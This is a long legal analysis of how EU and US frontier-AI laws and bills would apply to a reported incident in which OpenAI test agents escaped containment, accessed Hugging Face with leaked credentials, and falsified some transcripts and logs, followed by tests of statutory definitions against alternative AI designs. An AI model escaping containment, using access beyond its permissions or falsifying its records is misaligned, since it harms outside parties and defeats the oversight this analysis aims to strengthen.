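Laws that apply only on release do not cover incidents of this kind. Article 2(8) of the EU Act excludes research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real servers, but OpenAI had not set out to test them there, so this probably does not count as real-world testing. A company that deliberately tested an agent on the open internet could therefore face more duties than one whose agent got there by accident.

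SB 53 covers internal use as well as release. Provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and require incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. The break-in still did not lead to a mandatory report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) considers it "far from clear" whether the incident had to be reported under California, New York or Illinois law.

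Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California State Assembly describes these risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm of either kind from the break-in.

The part about deception is closer. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. A regulator could argue that OpenAI had designed the test to measure attacks on practice software, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.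 The two sides would also have a preliminary dispute over whether the prototype met SB 53's computation threshold, because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used in training.

A reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the break-in any sooner. It disclosed one day after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, within both California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit. A duty to report near misses could have made more difference, because it might have applied to the events of May and June. It would also bind a company less willing to disclose. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

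A better reporting trigger would depend on where the effects occur. A developer would have to report whenever its AI gained unauthorised access to a computer outside the developer's control, even if the activity began in a test. It would also have to report internally, and in serious cases to the regulator, when an agent escaped a barrier meant to contain it. Both duties would apply whether or not the model had been released or anyone had been injured, and however the model was trained.

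### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress have proposed two bills that would apply to agents more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the first, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. A 13 July draft of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require covered companies to be able to stop their AI, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps.

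The draft defines "covered technology" as an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. "AI system" includes any software or hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, so agents are covered by the term. The definition of covered technology does not mention pretraining, data or a foundation model, which makes it more neutral than the FRONTIER Act in that respect, although it still depends on the cost of computing.

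A company falls under the draft only if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates covered technology or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to others, for example through an online service.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The software company from the earlier example meets the first two conditions if the computation used to train the bought model counts. The draft is unclear on this, but the phrase "a system that incorporates such technology" suggests that it should count. The revenue condition would exclude most agent builders, and TechTarget expects the bill to affect mainly large AI developers and system builders. The draft also applies to large companies that operate someone else's model, although Rep. Ted Lieu's office summarises it as a bill about "covered developers".

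The draft would work less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped that environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on test tasks, and that the draft does not define "other structured testing". The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain why it does not address agents that escape from a test.

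Outside testing, the draft is instead too broad. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that misunderstood a request and reorganised the wrong folder would arguably qualify, and the company would have 15 days to report it. The drafters could solve both problems by removing the testing exclusion where a test affects outsiders and by adding a minimum level of harm or danger.

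### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the other bill in September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, to write standards and guidelines on securing agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes what the standards would help organisations do:

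- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their networks;
- verify who built and operates each agent;
- monitor agents for theft of data, hidden instructions and behaviour outside approved limits; and
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

The bill covers agents on an organisation's own network, whoever trained the underlying model, so it does not need to define a frontier model or set a compute threshold. It would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

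The two bills would apply at different times. An organisation following NIST's standards would check an agent's identity and permissions before and during its work. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers what a large company can do after something has gone wrong. An order to shut down a model could interrupt thousands of harmless agents along with a few dangerous ones. The Act's option to suspend a single account or pattern of use is less disruptive, but the company can use it only if it can tell its agents apart.

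Several of the Stop Rogue AI Act's supporters have commercial reasons to back it. GoDaddy sells domain names. Infoblox sells network management products and wants the standards to build on the domain name system. Existing infrastructure may well be the cheapest option, but NIST would need to compare it with alternatives that wouldn't earn these companies money.

### Can a law deal with thousands of short-lived agents?

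One objection to regulating instances is that there are too many of them and they disappear too quickly. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for one set of tests. Officials could not license each one, and a public register of running agents would quickly be out of date.

Like telephone calls, AI agents can be numerous and short-lived. Regulators do not approve each call, but telephone companies record which numbers were connected and when. An operator could similarly give each agent an identifier when it starts, linked to a record of the model, the responsible company, the agent that launched it and the systems it may use. The record would remain after the agent finishes. Because permissions would attach to the identifier, the operator could cut off one agent, or every agent it had launched, without shutting down the model for everyone else.

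The July incident supports giving agents separate identities, but it also shows that these help only if every route an agent can use checks them. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the service through which they first communicated. A shared login makes it hard to tell which agent did what or to cut off only one. OpenAI removed that login from new work in early July, but agents were communicating through the same service again by 8 July.

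Logs can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of them small and apparently experimental. Agents also changed some activity logs, though the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. A law that requires logs should require operators to keep them in storage that the agents cannot write to. It should also require monitoring, since OpenAI had alerts in June and did not stop the tests.

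Identifiers would give less protection to outsiders. The agents entered Hugging Face partly by using real users' login details that had been exposed online, so Hugging Face would have seen a user's account, not an agent's identifier. A criminal running an open model can also leave the identifier out. Services could refuse sensitive requests from anyone without verified identification, but this would also burden ordinary users, so it makes more sense for changes to a bank's systems than for reading a public web page.

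A public register could still be useful if its entries described operators and kinds of deployment instead of individual instances. For example, a company might register that it runs up to 5,000 agents on a named model and lets them make payments. It would update the entry when it changed the model or the permissions, not each time an agent started. To exempt small users, legislators could require entries only for agents that can spend significant sums, change important outside systems or launch many other agents.

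### Groups of agents that belong to different companies

The break-in was a simple case of group responsibility because OpenAI operated all the agents. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, focuses on the harder case, in which different companies' agents interact. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent and several suppliers' sales agents might push one another into a series of orders that leaves hospitals short of a medicine, even if each agent stays within its permissions and each order looks reasonable by itself.

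EU law gives little help with such a case. The code of practice for general-purpose models mentions risks that emerge only when agents interact, but according to Gardhouse and Oueslati it does not explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. A policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has also found possible gaps in the EU rules and recommends continuous oversight (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). This would help to detect the medicine shortage, but somebody would still need the authority to stop the agents.

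A law cannot usefully place duties on a group of agents, because the group has no fixed membership and no money to pay a fine. The duties have to fall on the people and companies that control its parts. Each operator could be responsible for its own agents' permissions, the owner of a shared platform for monitoring communication on it, and the model's developer for testing how the model behaves when many copies interact. In the July incident, OpenAI would have had all three duties.

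For this purpose, a drafter could define a group as two or more agent instances that exchange information or assign work to one another, whether or not anyone intended them to. Covering unintended interaction matters because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. The definition would apply both to copies of one model and to agents built in different ways.

Compensation needs a separate rule, because a victim may be unable to prove which of several hundred agents caused the damage. A legislator could let the victim claim from any operator whose agents contributed materially to the harm, and let that operator recover a share from the others. Operators would then have a reason to keep good logs, since an operator without them could not show that its agents played only a small part.

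## Testing a draft against other ways of building AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted as a group in a way that no frontier law specifically addressed. Before a bill passes, drafters can look for such gaps by imagining a dangerous system, supposing its developer had built it differently, and checking whether the bill's wording still covers it.

### The procedure

1. Describe a system that would plainly worry the legislature, including what it can do, who can use it and how its developer made it. Apply the draft to it. If the draft misses even this system, rewrite it before going further.
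2. Change one fact about how the developer made the system. Keep its abilities and its users the same.
3. Apply the draft phrase by phrase to the changed system, and follow every defined term to its own definition.
4. Record "covered", "not covered" or "arguable", with the phrase that decides the answer. "Arguable" means that a competent lawyer could defend either answer without giving a word an unusual meaning.
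5. Put a harmless system through the same text.

The danger stays the same, so if the answer changes after step 2, some phrase has made coverage depend on technique. Having a second person argue the company's side helps, because drafters know what they meant by each phrase and tend to read it that way.

Testers should work from the official text, because summaries can leave out small words that affect the meaning. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, lists training by self-supervision as an element of the EU definition. Anyone testing from that list would wrongly record a system trained purely by reinforcement learning as "not covered".

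The imagined system's training computation should be well above or below any computation threshold in the draft, unless the test is of the threshold itself. The European Commission accepts estimates of training computation with an error of up to 30%, so a developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations could in good faith report 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### The starting system

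The starting system is a single neural network with 200 billion parameters. Its developer trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of web pages, books and code, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It writes text and code, and it can break into a power company's control network without human help. The developer designed it for general use and sells access in the EU and the United States.

All six texts tested below cover this system. They include Executive Order 14110, which was revoked, and SB 1047, which was vetoed. Their wording is still worth testing because drafters reuse it, as H.R. 8094 does with the order's phrase about self-supervision. The test uses only the equal-performance clause of May 2024 from SB 1047, and it uses the July bill for the FRONTIER Act, not the rewrite announced in November.

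### Six other ways to build it

**A text model that generates by diffusion.** Most language models write one token after another. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it competitive with a conventional model of similar size. Training took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations by the Commission's formula, slightly above the threshold in the EU guidelines. Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. This design serves as the control case because it is still trained to predict hidden words in a broad collection of text, so no answer should change. If one does, the tester has probably read something into the draft.

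**A world model trained on video.** A world model predicts how a scene will change and uses the predictions to choose actions. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. The imagined version is far more capable and could sabotage a power station by operating the equipment. It produces plans as control signals, never as language. Because this design changes both the training data and the output, the tester has to note which change determines each answer.

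**An agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.** The developer starts with an untrained network and trains it on thousands of kinds of simulated computer tasks, where it types commands and receives rewards. Training takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and the developer collects no data set. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will come to learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. The proposal is serious, but nobody has built a broadly capable agent this way. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that is one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. Shen and colleagues explain why an untrained network would earn almost no rewards in language tasks.

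**A system that keeps learning in use** starts as an ordinary language model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, then adjusts its own weights as it works. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version that writes its own training material from new information and trains on it, so that the change lasts. Repeated updates made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier, which is one reason companies do not yet sell systems like this for general use.

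**Forty specialists under one coordinator.** In this design, a small program divides each job among forty separate models, each trained with 10^25 operations to write text about one field, such as chemistry or network security. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in such a patchwork of less capable agents. The agents at OpenAI had already divided their work, although they were copies of the same few models.

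**A general program found by automated search.** A computer generates candidate programs, tests them, keeps the best and varies them, using 3 × 10^26 operations in all. The final program is ordinary code with no trained weights. This is the most remote of the six cases. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to propose changes to programs. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. The rule runs without a neural network, but assigning jobs is all it does. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for better versions of a whole programming agent. The search raised the agent's score on a standard test from 20% to 50%, but the agent still called a pretrained language model for every step.

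### Results

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of these designs, so every entry below is an interpretation of the wording. The EU guidelines column applies only the numerical criterion, not the exceptions that allow the Commission to depart from it.

| Design | Article 3(63) | EU guidelines' criterion | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | SB 1047's equal-performance clause |
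|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion text model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Video-trained planner | Covered: "wide range of distinct tasks" | Not covered: "language" | Covered: "broad data" | Arguable: "generality of output" | Arguable: "benchmarks commonly used" |
| Simulation-trained agent | Covered: "including where" | Covered: text includes code | Arguable: "generally uses self-supervision" | Arguable: "broad data set" | Arguable: "benchmarks commonly used" |
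| System that learns in use | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered at release: 10^26; arguable later | Arguable: "reasonably be expected" |
| Forty specialists | Arguable: "an AI model" | Covered, one specialist at a time | Arguable: "component" | Arguable: "original training run" | Arguable: "artificial intelligence model" |
| Program found by search | Arguable: "an AI model" | Not covered: "parameter updates" | Not covered: "parameters" | Not covered: "trained" | Not covered: "trained" |

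SB 1047 also had a plain threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have covered the diffusion model, the planner and the simulation-trained agent even without the clause.

### The agent without a data set

The order's description, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), requires both "broad data" and a model that "generally uses self-supervision". A regulator would have to win both arguments to cover the simulation-trained agent, while its developer would need to win only one. If a court were equally likely to decide each point either way, and the two decisions were independent, the regulator's chance would be:

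0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the only remaining argument is about the data set, a condition that has little to do with danger. If the developer first trained the network for a day on a varied collection of web pages, the doubt about whether the data set was broad enough would mostly disappear, although nearly all of the agent's ability would still come from the simulation.

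The two texts share one column in the table, but they define the underlying term "artificial intelligence model" differently. SB 53 refers to a system with "explicit or implicit objectives". The U.S. House bill borrows a definition from a 2020 statute, under which an AI system works towards "human-defined objectives". If the agent had invented its own goals inside the simulation, its developer could argue that the federal bill doesn't apply, but the same argument would fail in California. A tester who compared only the definitions of "foundation model" would miss this difference, because those definitions are almost identical.

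The result also depends on which operations count. If running the simulated world used more than two thirds of the 3 × 10^26 operations, the network's own share would be below 10^26. The US texts count the computing power "used" to train the model, and the better reading includes the simulation, because the training could not have happened without it. The developer would argue that running a simulated office supports training without being part of it, as lighting the building does.

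The EU guidelines give a formula for estimating computation from hardware, and it does not depend on the training method:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that peak the developer achieves. With 100,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 and 50% use, 3 × 10^26 operations take 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. The formula doesn't specify whether N should include the chips that run the simulation. For the 10^23 threshold this would hardly matter, because even 1% of the total is 3 × 10^24, or 30 times the threshold.

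### When the output is a plan

The EU guidelines' criterion excludes the video-trained planner because it produces no language and generates neither images nor video from text. That result depends on details that don't affect how dangerous the planner is. If the planner wrote its plans in a programming language, it would meet the criterion, because the Commission counts code as text. If it predicted the future by generating video clips in response to a written instruction, it would qualify through "text-to-video". A planner built on the same principle as V-JEPA 2, which predicts abstract summaries of a scene instead of pictures, would not qualify.

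The Commission's exception should still cover the planner, since a model that fails the criterion counts if it is general and competent at many tasks. But either the provider has to classify its model without the simple test the guidelines were meant to supply, or the Commission has to find the model without the provider's prompting. Both are possible, and an honest company would probably ask, but a dishonest company would have a respectable argument for staying quiet.

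The word "output" makes the US texts hard to apply, since control signals are all of one kind even when their effects vary widely. SB 1047's clause raises a separate measurement problem because it judges performance by "benchmarks commonly used" for foundation models, and in 2024 most of these consisted of text questions. The planner would score zero on such a test. The simulation-trained agent might also do badly, since it was trained to type commands and not on texts about subjects such as history. A regulator could reply that some common benchmarks already used images and video, so both entries are arguable.

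### Learning that continues after release

The system that learns in use changes status without anybody deciding to build a new model. It starts 8 × 10^25 operations below the US threshold. If its developer spends 2 × 10^23 operations a day on updating it, it reaches the threshold after:

8 × 10^25 ÷ 2 × 10^23 = 400 days

SB 53 counts later modifications that "the developer applies" to an existing foundation model. Daily updates on the developer's own computers fit that phrase reasonably well. Suppose instead that 1,000 customers each run a copy that learns from their work and uses 10^23 operations over a year. Together the copies use 10^26, but no single copy comes near the threshold, and the customers arguably applied the modifications. If the copies then shared what they had learned, the regulator would want to add their totals, but the text gives no rule for doing so.

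The EU result is simpler because 2 × 10^25 is already above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the system had instead begun with 8 × 10^24 operations and then learned for a year, its provider would face two conflicting official statements. The guidelines tell providers to monitor computation "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", while recital 111 counts work done "prior to deployment". The Commission could treat each day's updated version as a new deployment, so that the previous day's learning took place before it, but a provider could hardly have been expected to guess that reading.

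SB 1047's clause might have covered the system from the start. By 2026, developers could get much more from 2 × 10^25 operations than in 2024, so somebody could reasonably have expected the system to match a 2024 model trained with five times as many. Whether the clause applied would have depended on expert evidence about efficiency. The system's later learning would have mattered less, because the clause based expectations on the quantity of computing power.

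### Forty models or one?

The forty specialists used a total of 4 × 10^26 operations, more than the starting system did. Whether that total matters depends on whether the specialists count as one model. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which makes it easier to treat them as one. The table applies the Act's phrases to the specialists both as a single model and as separate models.

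| SB 53 | One specialist | The whole group |
|---|---|---|
| A "machine-based system" | Met | Met |
| "Trained on a broad data set" | Doubtful, because it covers one field | Met if the forty data sets count together |
| "Designed for generality of output" | Not met | Met |
| "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Doubtful | Met |
| More than 10^26 operations | Not met, at 10^25 | Met if the totals are added |
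| "The original training run" | One run | Forty runs |

A regulator would rely on the definition of an AI model, and the company on the singular "run". The regulator has the better case, because a legislature that defined a model as a system presumably accepted that a system can have parts, and the company designed these parts to work together. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee records a similar definition in an early version of SB 1047, so a regulator could have made the same argument under that version.

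The argument for treating the forty specialists and their coordinator as one model is weaker under Executive Order 14110. The order defined an AI model as "a component of an information system" and defined an AI system separately, so it evidently treated a model as smaller than a system. A regulator could still say that the specialists and coordinator together form one component of a larger product that also includes an interface and filters.

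The EU result is the most awkward. Each of the forty specialists took more than 10^23 operations to train and generates text, so all of them meet the criterion. But each is competent in only one field, so the exception for narrow models probably excludes them all. Only the group as a whole can perform many tasks, and the Act would ordinarily call the group a system rather than a model. Caputo had warned that the Act's choice of the word "model" was becoming a problem as systems and agents grew more important.

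The Commission could draw on its guidelines, which use "model" in "a broad sense" because developers combine and derive models in so many ways. The guidelines also add up the computation when a developer merges the weights of several models into one network. If the company merged its specialists, the total would be 4 × 10^26, far above the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk. If it leaves them separate and has a coordinator call them, no rule adds up their computation. Each specialist took exactly 10^25 operations, and the presumption requires more than 10^25, so the company could avoid it for all forty.

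### A program with no parameters

The order's definition of an AI model was broad enough to cover a program found by search, since it included "computational" as well as machine-learning techniques. But its description of a dual-use foundation model excluded the program by requiring tens of billions of parameters. The drafters probably did not intend to exclude a program that could attack a power grid. They were describing the large models of 2023, and size was a convenient way to identify them.

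SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act probably don't cover a system found by program search, because both use the word "trained". To apply them, a regulator would have to show that the search was training and that the tasks used to score candidate programs were a broad data set. Engineers who search for programs do sometimes call those tasks a training set, which gives the regulator some argument, but ordinary usage is against it on both points. SB 1047's clause also uses "trained". The FRONTIER Act adds a further obstacle because it borrows a definition of AI that refers to a system that abstracts its perceptions "into models".

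The EU guidelines produce an odder result because they count training computation in two ways. For the 10^23 criterion, they count only the amount "directly contributing to parameter updates". The program has no parameters to update, so its total is zero. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, however, providers should generally count all the computation that contributed to its capabilities, which would include the search. The program's total would then be 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

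Article 3(63) itself fits other ways of building AI better, because it does not mention parameters or require any particular kind of training. It is unclear whether a program without weights is "an AI model", but recital 97's emphasis on function supports treating it as one.

### Two texts without a data condition

The AI Kill Switch Act instead uses computing cost and revenue to decide which systems it covers. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, the 3 × 10^26 operations used for four of the designs would cost $150 million, and the forty specialists would cost $200 million, so all five designs would exceed the bill's $100 million threshold. The July draft covers AI systems "developed with" that much computing power, so it would probably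 include the search as well as the simulation. It would miss the system that learns in use, which cost only $10 million to start, and any of the six that had not yet earned enough revenue.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model." If the benchmark is good, none of the six changes in construction should affect the result. But because the standard is classified, developers and legislators cannot check in advance whether the benchmark assumes, for example, that every system answers in English.

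### Testing for overreach

A draft can pass all six tests by covering everything, so it also has to face harmless systems.

A speech transcriber trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on recordings about every subject can still only write down what people say. Its data set is broad, as SB 53 requires, and it can print almost any sentence, so a regulator could say that its output is general. Its developer would answer that the model was designed for one task and that nobody could easily adapt it to many. The developer should win, but the phrase "generality of output" does little to support that result. It fits the transcriber rather well, yet casts doubt on whether the law covers a planner that could sabotage a power station, because the planner's signals are all alike. The transcriber also meets the EU criterion, but the Commission's exception for narrow models excludes it.

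A weak general model is harder to exclude. A homework tutor trained in 2030 with 1.2 × 10^26 operations might be worse than free models at everything and unable to help with any dangerous task. Executive Order 14110's description would exclude the tutor because it lacks dangerous abilities, unless someone could easily add one. In the EU, its provider could rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the tutor is far behind the most advanced models. SB 53 has no such exception, although a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

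SB 1047's clause did the most to cover efficient dangerous models, but it was also the most likely to cover harmless ones. It compared every later model with the standard of 2024, so it would have covered even a much cheaper tutor. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared the clause would catch more and more small models over time.

Harmless counterparts also help check a particular reading. If "model" can mean a group of forty, it includes forty regional weather models run by one scheduler. But that group could only forecast the weather, so it would fail the conditions on generality. Reading "model" broadly is safe as long as those conditions remain.

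### Are imagined systems a good guide?

There are good reasons to distrust this exercise. Its six designs reflect what researchers were discussing in 2025 and 2026, and the technique that matters in 2032 may not be among them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that it is often difficult to predict whether or how a statutory definition will become ambiguous. A legislature that rewrote its bill for every hypothetical design could also make the wording too general for real companies to apply.

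The paper's own historical case supports arguments both for and against this kind of testing. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Testing the rule against an office computer five years ahead would have shown that the threshold would soon cover ordinary machines, but foreseeing that the measure would become obsolete would have taken much more imagination.

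The exercise also assumes that the changed system is as dangerous as the original, which a sceptic might dispute. An agent that had never read human writing might be good at hacking but unable to give a novice instructions for a weapon. Legislators might then have a reason to treat it differently. If so, they should write that reason into the law in terms of what the system can do, since "broad data set" would express it obscurely.

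The best reply to the first objection is that the test examines the words already in the draft, so it does not depend on a correct forecast. A drafter does not have to expect a general program without weights to be built to see that the same program gets two very different totals under the EU guidelines, or that a parameter count was never the order's purpose. The imagined system only has to be clear enough to show what a phrase requires, so that the drafter can ask whether anyone meant to require it.

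To decide whether a gap deserves new wording, a drafter should consider how close the design is to being built, how dangerous it would be and how much less certain the new wording would make the rule. Models that plan from video and systems that learn in use already exist in small versions, and agents have already divided work among themselves, so drafters should close the gaps affecting those designs first. The gap affecting programs found by search can wait, unless the phrase that excludes them serves no purpose. The order's parameter count is such a phrase, because the order's other conditions already limited the description to general models with dangerous abilities.

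## Giving someone the power to update the definition

A drafter may leave a technique out of a definition because it is remote, as with programs found by search, but somebody must then close the gap if the technique starts to work. The legislature can amend the law, but that may take years or never happen. Several texts on frontier AI therefore provide for a delegated update, in which the legislature empowers an agency or executive body to change a definition or threshold. In others, officials can only propose a change.

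| Text | Status | Who acts | What can change | Can it bring more models in? | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | Enacted | European Commission | Thresholds for systemic risk, plus added benchmarks and indicators | Yes | Three months for Parliament or Council to object, extendable to six |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed | Government Operations Agency | Computation thresholds | Rarely, because of a fixed cost condition | A regulation |
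| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Replaced | Attorney General | Definition of a large developer | Only from well-resourced developers at the frontier | A regulation |
| SB 53, final version | Enacted | Department of Technology recommends | Three definitions | Yes, if the legislature agrees | A new Act |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill | Secretary of Energy proposes | The whole definition of a covered system | Yes, if Congress agrees | A joint resolution of Congress |
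| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Figures for computation, revenue and spending | No | Rulemaking, then at least 180 days |

### The European Commission's power over the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds for systemic risk, and add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission could lower the threshold of 10^25 operations as well as raise it, because the article doesn't specify a direction. It also sets no date for a review, so "shall" puts little pressure on the Commission to act.

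Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting a change (a "delegated act"), then notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block the change within three months or extend that period by another three. If both say early that they will not object, the change takes effect sooner. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although that would not undo changes already in force.

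The European Commission cannot change the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model by delegated act. The definition is in Article 3(63), and Article 3 is not among the provisions listed in Article 97 that empower the Commission to adopt such acts. The Digital Omnibus added powers under two other articles to that list in July 2026, but none under Article 3. This does little harm at present, because the definition does not require any training method. It would matter for a system of forty specialist models under one coordinator, because the Commission could not add "or system" after "model" to cover it.

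It is less clear whether the Commission could stop using computation as a measure. It can amend thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks, which suggests adding a capability test alongside the computation threshold rather than replacing it.

Article 51(1)(b) gives officials a quicker route for a single model, letting them designate it by decision, either on their own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists what they should consider, including the quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can later ask for a reassessment. A dangerous model distilled with only 10^24 operations could come under the stricter rules this way without any change to the threshold, provided it was a general-purpose model and officials knew about it.

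The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By February 2026 a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an account of an internal note (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25. By then the discussion had lasted a year, twice the longest possible objection period, so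 the delay came from deciding whether to act rather than from the procedure.

The Commission can change its guidelines much faster. It raised the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model tenfold between April and July 2025, with no objection period. When it consulted companies on the draft, it said it would update the guidelines as necessary (European Commission, 2025). The trade publication PPC Land reports that reviews will draw on practical experience, enforcement and court rulings. Because guidelines are not binding, changing them is not strictly a delegated update, but it may affect a small company in much the same way.

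### How California replaced a power with advice

Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, California's Attorney General could have redefined a "large developer" by regulation, by January 2027 and every year after. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what the Attorney General would have had to consider, including thresholds in other laws, the views of interested groups, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are good criteria for any update power. If the Attorney General did nothing, the existing threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed.

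The draft also barred the Attorney General from adding developers that were less well resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this to the legislature with a proposal and wait for a new law. The Attorney General also could not change the separate definition of a "foundation model", so the broad-data condition would have remained.

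Legislators removed the power by September to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the Department of Technology has to assess recent developments each year and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The legislature doesn't have to follow the advice.

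"Foundation model" is also missing from this list. The department could work around the omission by recommending a definition of "frontier model" that no longer refers to foundation models. This would remove the broad-data condition from the coverage test without changing the definition of "foundation model".

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update part of the bill's definition, but another clause would have weakened that power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the Government Operations Agency could have set new computation thresholds from 2027. But the bill also required a model to meet a training cost threshold, which was fixed at $100 million. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations costs $50 million, so that model would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the computation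 threshold to 10^25.

### A new definition that waits for Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give an official broader power to propose changes to the definition but less power to decide on them. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from deploying an "advanced artificial intelligence system" without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A system qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. The definition sets no condition about data, so the bill would cover the simulation-trained agent that poses a problem under SB 53.

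The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the old one entirely, for example by switching from computation to capability. It would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as lawmakers reserving the right to decide when and how to recalibrate the threshold.

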